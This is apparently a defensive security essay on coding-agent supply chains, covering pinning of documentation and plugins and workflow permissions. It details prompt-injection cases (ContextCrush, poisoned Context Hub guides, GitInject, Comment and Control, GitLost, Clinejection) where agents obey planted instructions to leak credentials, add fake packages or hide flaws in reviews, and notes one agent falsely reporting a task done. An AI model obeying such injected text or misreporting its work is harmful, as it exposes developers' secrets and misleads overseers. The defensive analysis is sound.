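| Git's local settings | Hermes Agent, Qwen Code, Grok Build | Open in 0.21.0, 0.22.3 and 1.0.13 on 1 September 2026 |

A few days after the disclosure, paddo tested Claude Code 2.1.259 for the start-up flaw with a harmless script, which did not run. The test used non-interactive mode and did not cover the cloud review feature.

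### How many projects govern these files

*We Scanned 34,266 Repos* is the largest survey of agent configuration among these sources. It comes from Codacy, a company that sells tools for checking code. Codacy ran its AgentLinter program on instruction files in repositories belonging to 1,353 organisations, and the program flagged something in 1,604 repositories, or about 5%. The headline instead uses the share of organisations with at least one flagged repository, which was 26%.

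More than 13,000 of the problems concerned unclear writing, and nearly 5,000 concerned missing advice on how the agent should handle failures. Only about 1,150 were security issues, including 449 dangerous command permissions and 21 passwords or similar secrets stored in the files.

These numbers are hard to generalise. Codacy scanned only repositories where its feature was switched on, and it does not report how many of them had an instruction file. If most had none, the share of files with problems would be far above 5%. Codacy also does not report checking the program's findings manually, and it has a commercial reason to find many problems. The academic survey *Agent READMEs* found that few instruction files gave any guidance on security.

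Both surveys examined what the files contain, which reveals little about who can change them. Even a well-written `AGENTS.md` may be open to anyone with write access. Researchers could measure who controls these files in public GitHub projects, where anyone can read the `CODEOWNERS` file and the rulesets. They would need to count the projects that name an owner for their agent configuration and require that owner's approval for changes.

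## Pinning documentation and plugins to reviewed versions

Code owners can approve every line of a project's instruction files and still have no control over a page that the agent fetches from another website. Pinning keeps the agent on a reviewed version of that page. It also keeps out useful changes, so the project has to update the pinned version deliberately.

### Why agents fetch documentation while they work

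A language model learns about software libraries from its training data, but the libraries keep changing after training ends. The model may then call a function that has been removed or renamed. Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, tested 11 models on 270 such changes in popular Python libraries, asking for a short working example of each. When the models received only a brief description of the change, about 75% of their examples made some use of the new interface, and 42.55% of those examples ran. When they also received the full documentation, 66.36% ran.

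The models in that study, such as CodeLlama and GPT-4o-mini, are older and smaller than the ones in current coding agents, and the current ones would probably do better. But any model may have to use an interface newer than its training data. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a test of agents on business software, found that documentation helped most in those cases. For example, the file-storage company Box introduced its Hubs feature in July 2025. Without the documentation, Claude Haiku 4.5 tried to use an older feature, received empty responses, and reported that it had finished the task. With the documentation, it used the right interface and succeeded.

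Services such as Upstash's Context7 collect documentation for thousands of developers and deliver it to agents through an MCP server. A developer approves the server once, but the text the agent receives afterward depends on Upstash and on everyone who can contribute to its collection.

### ContextCrush

Upstash was aware of the danger. Its *Inside Context7's Quality Stack* (2025) described a reputation score for each source, based on factors such as the age of the organisation behind it and its number of followers. The score was meant to steer agents away from copies of well-known libraries. A detection model also scanned each code snippet before Context7 stored it, and blocked those it flagged with high confidence.

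Two months later, researchers at Noma Labs reported a way around these checks and named it ContextCrush. Context7 let library owners write "Custom Rules" to help agents interpret the documentation. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks*, Context7 delivered these rules to agents unfiltered. An attacker could register a library with a GitHub account, put hostile instructions in its rules, and wait for a developer's agent to ask about the library.

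In the researchers' demonstration, the rules instructed the agent to find files containing passwords, send their contents to a repository the attacker controlled, and delete local files under the pretext of cleanup. The agent received these rules with genuine documentation, through a server the developer had chosen to trust. The researchers also warned that attackers can manipulate popularity rankings and trust scores to make a malicious library look credible.

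Noma disclosed the flaw on 18 February 2026, and Upstash deployed a fix on 23 February that sanitises the rules. Infosecurity Magazine calls the flaw critical but reports no evidence that anyone exploited it. NVD's *CVE-2026-75130 Detail* (2026), the US government's public record of the flaw, gives it a medium severity score of 6.4 out of 10. The score's components show no harm to Context7 itself but severe harm to connected systems.

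The record lists Context7 "through 2.1.2" as affected, but pinning the server program to a different version would probably not have protected users, because the hostile rules came from Upstash's online service, not the program's files. To control what an agent reads, a project has to pin the text itself.

### The Context Hub experiment

Context Hub, which the AI researcher Andrew Ng introduced, is another collection of documentation for agents, with more than 1,000 guides. Anyone can propose a new or revised guide through a pull request. In March 2026, Shmueli tested what would happen if the maintainers merged a poisoned guide (*"Stack Overflow for AI Agents" Sounds Great*).

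Shmueli wrote two such guides, one for Stripe Checkout, a well-known payment service, and one for Plaid Link, a less familiar tool for connecting bank accounts. Each guide included a nonexistent software package in its installation commands and code examples. It also instructed the agent to add a rule to the project's CLAUDE.md requiring the package. Shmueli served the guides from a local disk and did not upload them to Context Hub.

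Claude Code then set up a small Python project in a closed environment, using Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus at one of four levels of reasoning effort. Each combination of model, effort level and guide had ten runs, for a total of 240. After each run, a script searched the project's Python code, its CLAUDE.md and its list of required packages for the fake name.

| Guide and outcome | Haiku | Sonnet | Opus |
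|---|---|---|---|
| Plaid: added the fake dependency | 40 of 40 (100%) | 21 of 40 (53%) | 0 of 40 |
| Plaid: changed CLAUDE.md | 35 of 40 (88%) | 23 of 40 (58%) | 0 of 40 |
| Plaid: warned the user | 0 of 40 | 19 of 40 (48%) | 30 of 40 (75%) |
| Stripe: added the fake dependency | 40 of 40 (100%) | 14 of 40 (35%) | 0 of 40 |
| Stripe: changed CLAUDE.md | 36 of 40 (90%) | 23 of 40 (58%) | 15 of 40 (38%) |
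| Stripe: warned the user | 0 of 40 | 19 of 40 (48%) | 9 of 40 (23%) |

Haiku added the dependency every time and never warned the user. Opus never added it, but with the Stripe guide it often wrote the package into CLAUDE.md as a project requirement. A later session, perhaps with a weaker model, could read that line and install the package. The change to CLAUDE.md would still have to go through a pull request, so requiring a code owner's approval would give the project a second chance to catch it.

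Agents sometimes gave a warning and changed the files anyway. Shmueli reports that this happened with the package in some sessions, but does not say how often. The published counts suggest that it was uncommon for the dependency. With the Plaid guide, the number of Sonnet runs with a warning and the number with the fake dependency add up to ten at every effort level, as they would if Sonnet either warned or added the dependency in each run, but never both. For CLAUDE.md, the counts imply that Sonnet both warned and made the change in at least four runs.

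More reasoning did not reliably help. Opus warned about the Plaid package in 5 of 10 runs at the lowest reasoning effort and in all 10 at the highest. But with the Stripe guide, it changed CLAUDE.md once at the lowest effort and four times at the highest.

The prompts made the attack easier. The system prompt told the agent always to consult Context Hub and follow the setup steps in the documentation, and the user's request repeated part of these instructions. Shmueli did not test a more neutral prompt, so the rates apply to agents told to trust the guide. However, developers do give agents such instructions, and genuine guides often require an extra package. To detect the attack, the agent would have had to check whether the package existed and who published it.

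Shmueli develops LAP, a competing tool that takes its documentation only from official specifications, and so had a commercial reason to find fault with Context Hub. But the simple text search and full table of counts make the results easier to trust. The experiment did not test whether the maintainers would have merged the guides. Shmueli gives indirect evidence on this, which is that the maintainers merged documentation within hours while three pull requests about security went unreviewed.

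A stored clean copy of the Stripe guide would have protected a project from a version poisoned later. If the project had first adopted the guide after the poisoning, it would have depended on its reviewer to notice the strange package.

### Branches, tags and commit hashes

Many references that seem to pin a version can later point to different content. Git has three common ways to refer to a version of a project, and only the commit hash always identifies the same content.

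| Reference | What it identifies | When it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Branch, such as `main` | The latest commit in a line of work | With every new commit |
| Tag, such as `v2.1` | One chosen commit, usually a release | When someone with sufficient access moves it, unless the project has locked it |
| Commit hash | One exact version of the files | Never |

In March 2025, attackers compromised tj-actions/changed-files, a component for automated workflows, and moved its tags to a malicious commit. The Hacker News' *Hackers Found a Way Around GitHub SHA Pinning* (2026) reports that the compromise reached more than 23,000 repositories, but teams using commit hashes were unaffected. Many projects still use movable references because they are shorter and bring in fixes automatically. Red Hat's security guide for plugins recommends pinning dependencies, but its sample code uses the movable references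 `v4` and `release/v1` for workflow components.

A hash fixes the content but does not identify the author. On GitHub, a fork, which is another user's copy of a project, shares stored commits with the original. An attacker can therefore put a malicious commit in a fork and refer to it as though it belonged to the original project. The hackers who hijacked the security scanner Trivy in March 2026 used this trick to pass off their code as part of GitHub's official checkout tool, and labelled it a security fix. Attackers used the same technique against another popular tool in May.

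GitHub's workflow lockfiles, which became generally available on 28 October 2026, make this harder. They record the exact commits that a workflow uses, including those of indirect dependencies, and accept only commits on a branch of the source repository. They do not establish that the code is safe. The Hacker News also points out that a pin does not cover any software the pinned component downloads when it runs. The article promotes a webinar by Chainguard, a company with an interest in selling further protection, but these limits follow from how the hashes work.

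To confirm that a pinned commit for documentation or a plugin belongs to the original project, a reviewer can clone that project in the usual way and look for the commit. A normal clone does not include commits that exist only in forks.

### A pinning procedure

Suppose a project uses version 4.2 of a payments library and wants its agents to read the library's checkout guide. The maintainers first choose the revision of the guide that describes version 4.2, even if a newer one exists, because the newer one may describe functions that the installed library lacks. If the guide is in Git, a maintainer records the full hash of the commit for the 4.2 release. If the guide exists only as a web page, the maintainer saves its text.

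A reviewer then scans the raw text for invisible characters and reads it, as they would an issue or an instruction file. They should check that every package the guide tells people to install exists and comes from a publisher they recognise, and question any request to change the project's own instruction files. Red Hat advises reviewers of skill files to look closely at setup sections and sample conversations, which people tend to skim. An example that shows a model reading a password file can act as an instruction to read one.

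The next step is to store the approved text in the project, along with a short record of where it came from:

```
source:    example-org/payments-docs
file:      guides/checkout.md
commit:    <full 40-character hash>
library:   payments 4.2
reviewed:  2026-12-01, by <name>
```

A project can instead store only a hash of the documentation. A script then downloads the documentation when an agent needs it, hashes it, and stops if the hashes differ. This suits documentation that is very large or that the project has no right to copy. A stored copy is simpler, and it remains available if the original site disappears.

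The agent must then read only that copy. A line in AGENTS.md that points to the folder helps, but the model may ignore it. The maintainers should also turn off any documentation servers and web-fetching tools the agent does not need, or block the agent's access to the live site. Otherwise, an agent that fails to find an answer in the approved guide may fetch the current one. An agent with network access could also follow any links to live pages in the stored text.

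When the project upgrades the library, a maintainer compares the old guide with the new one and reviews the difference:

```
git diff <old-hash> <new-hash> -- guides/checkout.md
```

The diff between the reviewed guide and its new version is usually much shorter than the whole guide. Putting the new guide in the same pull request as the library upgrade keeps their versions matched. If the guide has been rewritten, the reviewer still has to read all of it, because one bad line is easy to hide in a large diff.

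The same steps apply to a plugin, but the reviewer also has to read its scripts, hooks and tool connections, and turn off automatic updates. If the plugin connects to an outside MCP server, the pin does not cover what that server returns.

A pin preserves whatever the reviewer approved, including malicious content that the reviewer missed. If a project stored Shmueli's Stripe guide, every later session would get the same bad advice. The stored copy would remain even if Context Hub's maintainers discovered the attack and removed the guide. A maintainer who hears about the attack can use the record of the source to search for every project that uses the affected commit.

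### Documentation inside the package

Some library authors now make most of this procedure unnecessary by including the documentation in the package. The web framework Next.js has done this since version 16.2, according to the release notes for 16.3. It installs its guides in a folder beside its code and adds an instruction to AGENTS.md for agents to read the relevant guide before writing any code. Pinning the package to an exact version therefore also pins the documentation that matches it.

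The arrangement makes it harder to restrict changes to instruction files, because the framework's development server writes the note in AGENTS.md and puts it back if someone removes it. The server changes only the text between its own markers, but an update to the package can still change what every agent in the project reads at the start of a session. A code owner should therefore review that part of AGENTS.md when the package changes. An attacker who took over the package could poison the guides too, but could also put malicious code directly into the framework.

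### Plugin4Shell

Pinning works only if the program that installs a plugin respects the pin. In May 2026, researchers at AIR Security found that four major coding agents did not check that the installed plugin matched its pin. They published the flaw on 17 September in *Plugin4Shell*.

Agents install plugins from marketplaces, catalogues that list where to find each plugin. An entry can include a commit hash so everyone receives the version a reviewer approved. Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot downloaded the plugin's repository and ran a Git command to switch to that hash, but none of them verified which commit Git had selected.

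A Git branch can have almost any name, including 40 characters that look exactly like a commit hash. An attacker who controlled a plugin's repository could create a branch named after the approved hash, put malicious code on it, and make it the repository's default branch. When the agent requested the hash, Git used the branch with that name. The agent installed the attacker's code but reported the approved version as installed.

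Gemini CLI had a related flaw. It fetched the correct commit, then used Git to switch to `FETCH_HEAD`, Git's temporary name for what it has just fetched. If the repository's default branch was also named `FETCH_HEAD`, Git switched to that branch instead of the fetched commit.

Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, an article for The Next Web, describes the fix as a single line. After switching to the pinned version, the agent has to ask Git which commit it now has, and stop if the answer differs from the pin. In a shell script, the check might look like this:

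```
test "$(git rev-parse HEAD)" = "$PIN" || exit 1
```

Sakis (2026) notes in *Plugin4Shell*, a German technology blog post, that the attack can work without any action by the user when automatic updates are on. The attacker must control the plugin's repository, for example by stealing a maintainer's account or taking over a repository that has changed owners. This is realistic, since AIR Security also reports the takeover of repositories behind 925 skills that 134,000 agents were using.

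AIR Security's claim that millions of agents were affected calls for more caution. The company says GitHub rejects branch names that look like commit hashes, so the main attack requires a plugin hosted outside GitHub, although the Gemini CLI variant does not. AIR Security also sells a plugin marketplace and a plugin filter, and advertises both as unaffected in its report. The company calls Plugin4Shell the first supply-chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem, but ContextCrush had exposed a similar weakness in how documentation is delivered seven months earlier.

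Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR Security's account with the vendors' public pages on 27 September 2026. The table shows the position on that date.

| Agent | Fixed version | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2.1.179 | Anthropic confirmed the fix to AIR Security on 17 June, but the release notes do not mention it |
| Codex | 0.146.0 | The public list of changes includes the check, and AIR Security verified it on 12 August |
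| GitHub Copilot | None reported | Digital Matters found no public record of a fix |
| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google told AIR Security on 4 August that it was retiring the product and would not fix it |

The Hacker News reported on 18 September that the flaw had no CVE number and that none of the four vendors had published a security notice.

A marketplace cannot fully solve the problem, because the mistake happens inside the agent. To defend against the main attack, it can accept only plugins hosted on GitHub. A project can protect itself more thoroughly by copying the approved plugin into a repository it controls and installing it from there, because the original author cannot add a misleading branch to that repository.

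Red Hat's August 2026 guide says that Claude Code's marketplace offers no pinning by content hash, which seems to contradict AIR Security. The two may be describing different things. A catalogue's owner can add a hash to an entry, but a user who installs a plugin from an entry without one gets whatever is on the default branch. Users therefore need to check the entry for a hash before assuming that a plugin is pinned.

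### The harm done by outdated text

Never updating pins reduces a project's risk of hostile changes but increases its risk of obsolete advice. The closest measurement concerns instruction files that no longer match their own project's code. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) took three outdated lines from real projects and had agents fix bugs with each line left as it was, corrected or removed. The experiment covered 22 tasks and 732 runs with two models.

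In one project, the instruction file gave a command for running tests in a folder that had since moved. Agents used the old command in 78 of 80 runs. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, this added about two tool calls per run, a third more than with the correct command. The researchers detected no extra effort in the other two projects. In one of those, the agents never used the outdated line because their tasks didn't require it.

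The agents fixed the bug in nearly every run, whichever version of the line they had. But in 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the old test command, the first check of the repair ran no tests, while the shell reported success. No agent corrected the instruction file, so every later session would have the same problem. Removing the line helped less than correcting it, because Sonnet then had to work out how to run the tests.

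Outdated paths like these are fairly harmless because the agent soon gets an error, but bad advice about how to write code may not produce one. Mehtiyev and colleagues cite an experiment by Mohammadi and others in which agents chose the preferred coding practice in every scored decision when the project's written standard recommended it, in 33% when there was no standard, and in none when the standard recommended a worse practice. An old guide that recommends an unsafe function could likewise lead agents to use it, and the resulting code might pass every test.

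The experiments support keeping documentation current but not fetching it live, although they are sometimes taken as a reason to do so. Ashik and colleagues put a fixed copy of the documentation in each prompt. Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* reports that agents passed every test of new Next.js features when the project's AGENTS.md contained a compact index of the documentation. Agents that had to get the same knowledge through a skill passed at most 79% of the tests. A summary of the results, *AGENTS.md Outperforms Skills in Vercel Agent Evals*, gives 53% for agents with no documentation. Vercel develops Next.js and chose the tests, so other libraries may benefit less, but the agents did best with text that was already in the project.

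Correct code depends on documentation that matches the installed library. A pinned guide stays accurate while the library remains on the same version, whereas a live guide may already describe the next one. The usual mistake is to upgrade the library but forget the guide. An automated check can catch this by comparing the version in the guide's record with the version in the project's dependency list.

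Pinning makes security corrections harder to handle. A library's maintainers may discover that a recommended setting is dangerous and correct the guide without releasing new code. A project with a pinned copy will keep the old advice until somebody notices. None of these studies measured how often this happens or how many flaws it causes, so the size of the risk is unknown.

Maintainers can subscribe to security notices for the libraries they use and update the relevant guide as soon as a notice appears. But vendors do not always publish notices, as the fix for Plugin4Shell in Claude Code shows. Reviewing every pin on a regular schedule would eventually catch unannounced changes.

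Maintainers should review urgent corrections before other updates. Accepting anything labelled as a security fix without reading it would be faster, but the attackers who hijacked Trivy used that label. Until somebody has reviewed the new guide, the maintainers can remove the dangerous passage from their stored copy so that agents at least stop following it.

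## Limiting the damage when an instruction gets through

Reviewers miss some hostile text, and pinning a version preserves whatever they missed. A project therefore has to plan for an agent reading an injected instruction and obeying it. The easiest precaution is to add a line to AGENTS.md telling the agent not to run code that nobody has checked.

### Written security rules

Zhu and colleagues tested such rules in CIPR (Coding In Poisoned Repos), their benchmark with data-stealing scripts. The main part has 1,920 runs of Codex with GPT-5.4 in 20 projects. Each run combined one of four tasks, one of four ways of phrasing the request, and one of three levels of guidance: none, ordinary skill files collected from GitHub, or skill files plus security rules. The rules included a ban on running unverified code and a requirement to confirm before contacting the network.

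An attack counted as successful only if the stolen data reached a server that the researchers controlled. Attacks succeeded most often when agents ran the tests (45.5%), followed by preparing the environment (24.9%), adding a feature (14.8%) and fixing bugs (8.6%). The agents ran every command without human approval, so these rates do not apply to a developer who reads each command first. A rule about asking for confirmation may also be less effective when nobody is there to answer.

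The table breaks down the attack success rate by task and guidance, using the paper's detailed counts. The last row gives the alert rate.

| Task | No guidance | Ordinary skills | Skills and security rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | 44.7% | 48.8% | 43.1% |
| Prepare the environment | 29.6% | 26.3% | 18.8% |
| Add a feature | 11.9% | 16.9% | 15.6% |
| Fix a bug | 4.4% | 9.6% | 11.9% |
| All tasks | 22.6% | 25.5% | 22.3% |
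| Runs in which the agent gave a warning | 10.5% | 10.1% | 14.8% |

Agents with security rules warned users more often, but attacks succeeded about as often as with no guidance, frequently because the warning came too late. The rules may have helped somewhat with preparing the environment, where the attack success rate was lowest and agents gave a warning in 42.5% of runs. However, the drop from 26.3% to 18.8% could be due to chance, since each group had about 160 runs.

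Two runs in axios, a popular networking library, suggest why the task affects how an agent responds to a planted instruction. When the researchers asked the agent to set up the project, it inspected the package file, noticed the planted command, and warned the user before running anything. But when asked to run the tests, it read a poisoned test file, treated it as part of the test infrastructure, and ran it without comment. Agents usually read the poisoned file in both kinds of task, so they were not simply overlooking it.

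The program running the model also affected how often attacks succeeded. With no guidance, attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded in 22.6% of runs in Codex and 7.7% in OpenCode, a rival program. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, 6.6%. These comparisons are weak evidence of better security, because an agent that gives up early may never reach the trap. OpenCode completed fewer tasks than Codex, and according to the paper's records, Claude Code completed none in 610 runs, which suggests a fault in the setup or the scoring.

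A written rule takes a minute to add, and an extra warning may help a developer who is watching. The rule gives little protection to an agent that works alone, unless another program stops the agent when it gives a warning.

### A repository with no malicious command in it

Such rules also depend on the agent being able to tell a dangerous command from a routine one. In *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, Hall and Engelbrecht (2026) built a project in which every step looked routine. They built it for 0DIN, Mozilla's bug-bounty programme for AI systems.

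A developer asks Claude Code to get a newly cloned project running. The agent installs the listed packages and tries to start the program, which stops with an error message recommending a setup command. The agent treats this as an ordinary repair and runs the command. The setup script then fetches a line of text from the domain name system (DNS), which translates site names into network addresses, and runs that text as a command. In the demonstration, this gave the attacker remote control of the computer with the developer's permissions, along with any keys stored in the environment. The developer saw only two harmless lines about initialising the software.

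The harmful command was never in the repository, so a scan of its files for known malware would have found nothing. Pinning the project to a reviewed commit would not have helped either, because the attacker could change the command by editing the DNS record.

Hall and Engelbrecht write that every file in the project would pass review, but a reviewer should have objected to the script that runs whatever text an outside server returns. Such a script is dangerous even if the text is harmless today. The post describes a single demonstration and gives no success rate, but it does show that an agent can start an attack without reading any hostile instruction. The agent in the demonstration read only a plausible error message.

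The researchers want agents to show users everything a setup command will run, including scripts it calls and anything those scripts download. This would help, although an attacker's server could return one text for inspection and another when the command runs. The disposable environment that Datadog recommends for unfamiliar projects is safer, provided it also limits network access.

Network limits have to cover DNS too. Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* describes a flaw that let an injected instruction leak API keys inside DNS requests. Anthropic fixed it in June 2025. If a firewall blocks web traffic but allows any DNS lookup, an attacker can still send commands in and get secrets out.

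### GitInject's attacks on live workflows

An automated workflow may run with nobody watching, and its credentials are often more valuable than those on a laptop. Depending on its configuration, a GitHub job may receive, among other things, the repository token, cloud credentials, API keys for other services, and tokens for publishing packages (Microsoft, 2026).

*GitInject*, by Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, describes a program they built to attack such jobs under real conditions. It creates a temporary repository, installs a workflow for an agent, and submits a hostile issue or pull request. After the agent finishes, the program checks what it did and deletes the repository. Some attacks, such as those meant to make a reviewer overlook a flaw, leave no trace in the repository, so a language model judged these and the researchers checked its judgments by hand.

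Testing in real workflows matters because some attacks depend on details that simulations leave out. The researchers compared their results with three simulated tests of agent security. Of 14 attacks that worked on GitHub, AgentDojo missed ten and the other two missed all 14. For example, the simulations did not reproduce the token that GitHub's standard checkout tool leaves in the project's local Git settings.

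The researchers tested eleven attacks in 23 combinations of attack and workflow, and 15 of those combinations worked against at least one model. Agents from all four providers were vulnerable to at least one serious attack. The location of the instruction made a large difference. Six of nine models refused every instruction in the body of an issue or pull request, but seven obeyed both attacks delivered in an instruction file. One instruction to reveal Google's API key failed in all 15 runs when it was in the pull request's description, and succeeded in all 15 when it was in a GEMINI.md file that the same pull request added.

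Only Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both instruction-file attacks. Newer models have since replaced them, but the researchers warn against assuming that a new model will fix this weakness, because the most capable Gemini model they tested followed the injected instructions in both. They ran each attack only five times per model, and five successes out of five are consistent with a true success rate as low as 57%. They also changed the trigger in Google's workflow so that outsiders' pull requests could reach the project's secrets. Google documents this option with a warning, and the key theft applies only to projects that have chosen it.

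In one attack that required no credentials, the researchers submitted a security module that compared secret tokens unsafely, with a CLAUDE.md saying that another team reviewed such comparisons. Claude reported only unrelated problems, but it found the flaw when the CLAUDE.md was absent.

The researchers then tested defences against the nine attacks that used pull requests, and checked whether the agents could still complete five ordinary reviews.

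| Defence | Attacks that succeeded, of 9 | Ordinary reviews completed, of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 5 |
| Keep the token out of the local Git settings | 6 | 5 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 5 | 4 |
| Delete Markdown files before the agent starts | 3 | 4 |
| All three of the above | 2 | 4 |
| Run the agent only for trusted authors | 0 | 4 |
| All four of the above | 0 | 3 |
| Stop the agent from merging changes | 9 | 4 |

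Keeping the token out of the Git settings takes one line in the workflow, `persist-credentials: false`, and caused no problems in these tests. The filter for trusted authors stopped all nine attacks because they all came from outsiders, but it would also stop outsiders from getting an automated review. Deleting Markdown files blocked the instruction files in the test but would miss other formats, such as the TOML files from which Gemini CLI can load custom commands. The researchers did not test TOML files.

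Two attacks got past the first three defences combined. One used the pull request's description to persuade the agent to approve a flawed change, and the other used an enormous description to run up the project's bill. The second cost the project up to $1.11 per pull request, so it is a nuisance unless the attacker sends many.

### Comment and Control, and GitLost

Two disclosures in 2026 reached similar results with the vendors' own products. Aonan Guan found the first, with help from Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, and named it "Comment and Control" because the whole attack takes place within GitHub. *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (Guan, 2026) describes attacks on three agents. In July, Noma Security published the second, GitLost, which concerned GitHub Agentic Workflows, a new feature that lets a project describe an agent's job in plain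 language.

| Agent | What the outsider wrote | What the agent could reach | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | A pull request title | Anthropic's API key and the repository token | Anthropic blocked one command and added warnings to its documentation |
| Gemini CLI Action | An issue title and comments | The Gemini API key | Google paid a reward, and Guan mentions no fix |
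| GitHub Copilot's coding agent | An HTML comment in an issue, which a maintainer then assigned to Copilot | Four credentials, including GitHub tokens | GitHub called it a known limitation and said it was exploring further restrictions |
| GitHub Agentic Workflows (GitLost) | An issue | Other repositories in the organisation, some of them private | No fix in code as of July 2026 |

Anthropic rated the flaw in its tool critical, at 9.4 out of 10, but also said the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Anthropic blocked a command that lists running programs and can reveal their secrets. Guan points out that an agent can read the same secrets in other ways, and recommends naming the few tools an agent may use instead of trying to forbid every dangerous one.

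The attack on Copilot is more instructive because GitHub had built three barriers against it. GitHub removed secrets from the agent's shell, but other programs on the machine still held them and the shell could inspect those programs. It scanned changes for credentials before accepting them, but simple encoding hid the credentials from the scan. Its firewall blocked unknown sites but had to allow GitHub, so the agent delivered the secrets by committing them to a pull request. GitHub now filters out hidden comments, which Guan used to get the instruction in, but an attacker could still try putting an instruction in visible text.

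InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) describes how GitLost exposed private material without a stolen credential. The vulnerable workflow started when someone assigned an issue. Its agent read the issue, could reply with a public comment, and had read access to the organisation's other repositories, including private ones. The attacker's issue made the agent copy private material into its comment.

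Reporters disagreed about whom to blame for the leak. The Next Web's *'GitLost'* attributes it to a flaw in GitHub's product that cannot be fixed in code, while Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) attributes it to a misconfigured workflow. Both views are reasonable. GitHub cannot guarantee that a model will ignore a persuasive issue, but an agent that answers public issues rarely needs to read private repositories, and without that access this one would have had nothing private to post.

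In *Poisoning Claude Code*, RyotaK (2026) reports a flaw in Claude Code's GitHub workflow that could have let an attacker take over any repository using the workflow, including Anthropic's own. Attackers had already exploited variants of the misconfigurations RyotaK describes.

### Settings that limit an agent

**Token permissions.** A workflow file can set what its token may do, such as read code or edit issues, and a project should grant only what the job needs. GitLost shows that read access requires as much care as write access. The token that GitHub creates for each job covers only the job's own repository, so a project should be wary of replacing it with a broader one for convenience.

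**Secrets.** A job that an outsider can start should not hold cloud passwords or publishing tokens. By default, GitHub withholds secrets from workflows that run on pull requests from forks, but the `pull_request_target` trigger makes them available. A project should avoid combining that trigger with an agent that reads the pull request. The agent usually still needs an API key to call its model, so the project can create a separate key for this job with a low spending limit and keep it away from any tool the model controls.

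An agent that needs to run commands is safer with a short list of permitted ones than with an open shell, but the list has to exclude any command that can read arbitrary files. In *GitInject*, Google's workflow allowed only five simple commands for reading and printing text, and the file-search command was enough to find a token.

Embrace The Red's *Turning ChatGPT Codex Into A ZombAI Agent* recommends that developers write their own list of sites the agent may access instead of accepting a vendor's standard package-installation list, which may include sites an attacker can use. Even a strict list must usually include the platform where the agent posts its results. Comment and Control and GitLost both leaked data through GitHub, so network limits work best for an agent that has no secrets to reveal and little freedom in what it posts.

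A model's approval should never be enough on its own for an outsider to get a merge, a release or access to a more powerful agent. Stopping the agent from merging is not enough if a maintainer merges whatever it approves. In GitInject's tests, blocking merges left all four deceptive reviews just as misleading as before. A project can still use the model's verdict to add checks, but never to remove them. If the model finds a problem, a second person has to review the change, and if it finds nothing, the usual tests and human review still apply.

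### One labelling agent, before and after

Cline, an open-source coding agent, had a workflow that broke several of these rules. *Clinejection* (Willison, 2026) summarises an attack on it that Adnan Khan discovered. Whenever anyone opened an issue, the workflow put the issue's title in a prompt and ran Claude Code with a shell and permission to read and write files. A crafted title could make the agent run any command, and Khan traced a path from there to Cline's production releases. *GitInject* cites Cline's account of an unauthorised release in February 2026 as a case involving stolen credentials and cache poisoning, in which one job tampers with stored files that another job will reuse.

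Imagine a smaller project with a similar agent, whose only purpose is to label new issues as bugs, questions or documentation.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Who can start it | Anyone who opens an issue | Anyone who opens an issue |
| Repository token | Can change code, issues and pull requests | None for the model, and issues only for a separate script |
| Other secrets | A publishing token and the main API key | One API key with a spending limit |
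| Tools | Shell, file editing and web access | None, as the model only returns a word |
| Effect of the label | "Bug" starts an agent that writes a fix | Sorts the list, and a maintainer decides what to fix |

The new workflow separates the model from the permission to change anything:

```yaml
on:
  issues:
    types: [opened]

permissions: {}

jobs:
  suggest:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    outputs:
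      label: ${{ steps.model.outputs.label }}
    steps:
      - id: model
        uses: example-org/suggest-label@<full commit hash>
        with:
          api-key: ${{ secrets.LABEL_ONLY_KEY }}

  apply:
    needs: suggest
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    permissions:
      issues: write
    steps:
      - env:
          GH_TOKEN: ${{ github.token }}
          GH_REPO: ${{ github.repository }}
          ISSUE: ${{ github.event.issue.number }}
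          LABEL: ${{ needs.suggest.outputs.label }}
        run: |
          case "$LABEL" in
            bug|question|documentation)
              gh issue edit "$ISSUE" --add-label "$LABEL" ;;
            *)
              echo "Unexpected label"; exit 1 ;;
          esac
```

The line `permissions: {}` removes all of the token's permissions except those a job declares. In the first job, an imaginary component called `suggest-label` sends the issue's text to a model and returns the model's answer. The second job, which uses no model, applies the matching label if the answer is one of three allowed words and rejects anything else.

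An attacker might open an issue containing a hidden instruction to print the job's token, as in issue 28575. In the old workflow, a model that followed the instruction could run the command and expose a token that can modify the code. In the new workflow, the model has no shell and no access to the token. If it writes a command in its answer, the second job stops without running it.

Luna's behaviour in the replay of real attacks suggests that the attacker can still get an issue mislabelled. This does little harm as long as no label grants permission or starts a more powerful agent. The attacker can also waste money by opening many long issues. The project can limit this waste by cutting the text of each issue to a few thousand characters before sending it to the model.

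This design suits jobs with a small set of possible answers. An agent that reviews code has to write free text, and one that fixes bugs has to edit files and usually run tests. Such agents need more isolation and human review.

### Who can enforce each limit

A project can write many of these limits into its own files, but the files take effect only if some other program enforces them.

| Limit | Where people set it | What enforces it |
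|---|---|---|
| "Do not run unverified code" | Instruction file | Nothing, since the model may ignore it |
| Token permissions, and which secrets each job receives | Workflow file | GitHub |
| The agent's list of tools | Workflow file or agent settings | The program that runs the agent |
| Human approval before a merge or an outsider's workflow run | Repository or organisation settings | GitHub |
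| Network limits for an automated job | Settings of the machine or service that runs it | That machine or service |
| Isolation on a laptop, and which passwords the agent can reach | The developer's computer | The operating system or container |

Anyone who can change the workflow file can loosen its limits, so the file needs a code owner. Settings outside the repository are harder to review because changes to them do not appear in pull requests. An administrator has to check them separately, particularly after adding a new agent.

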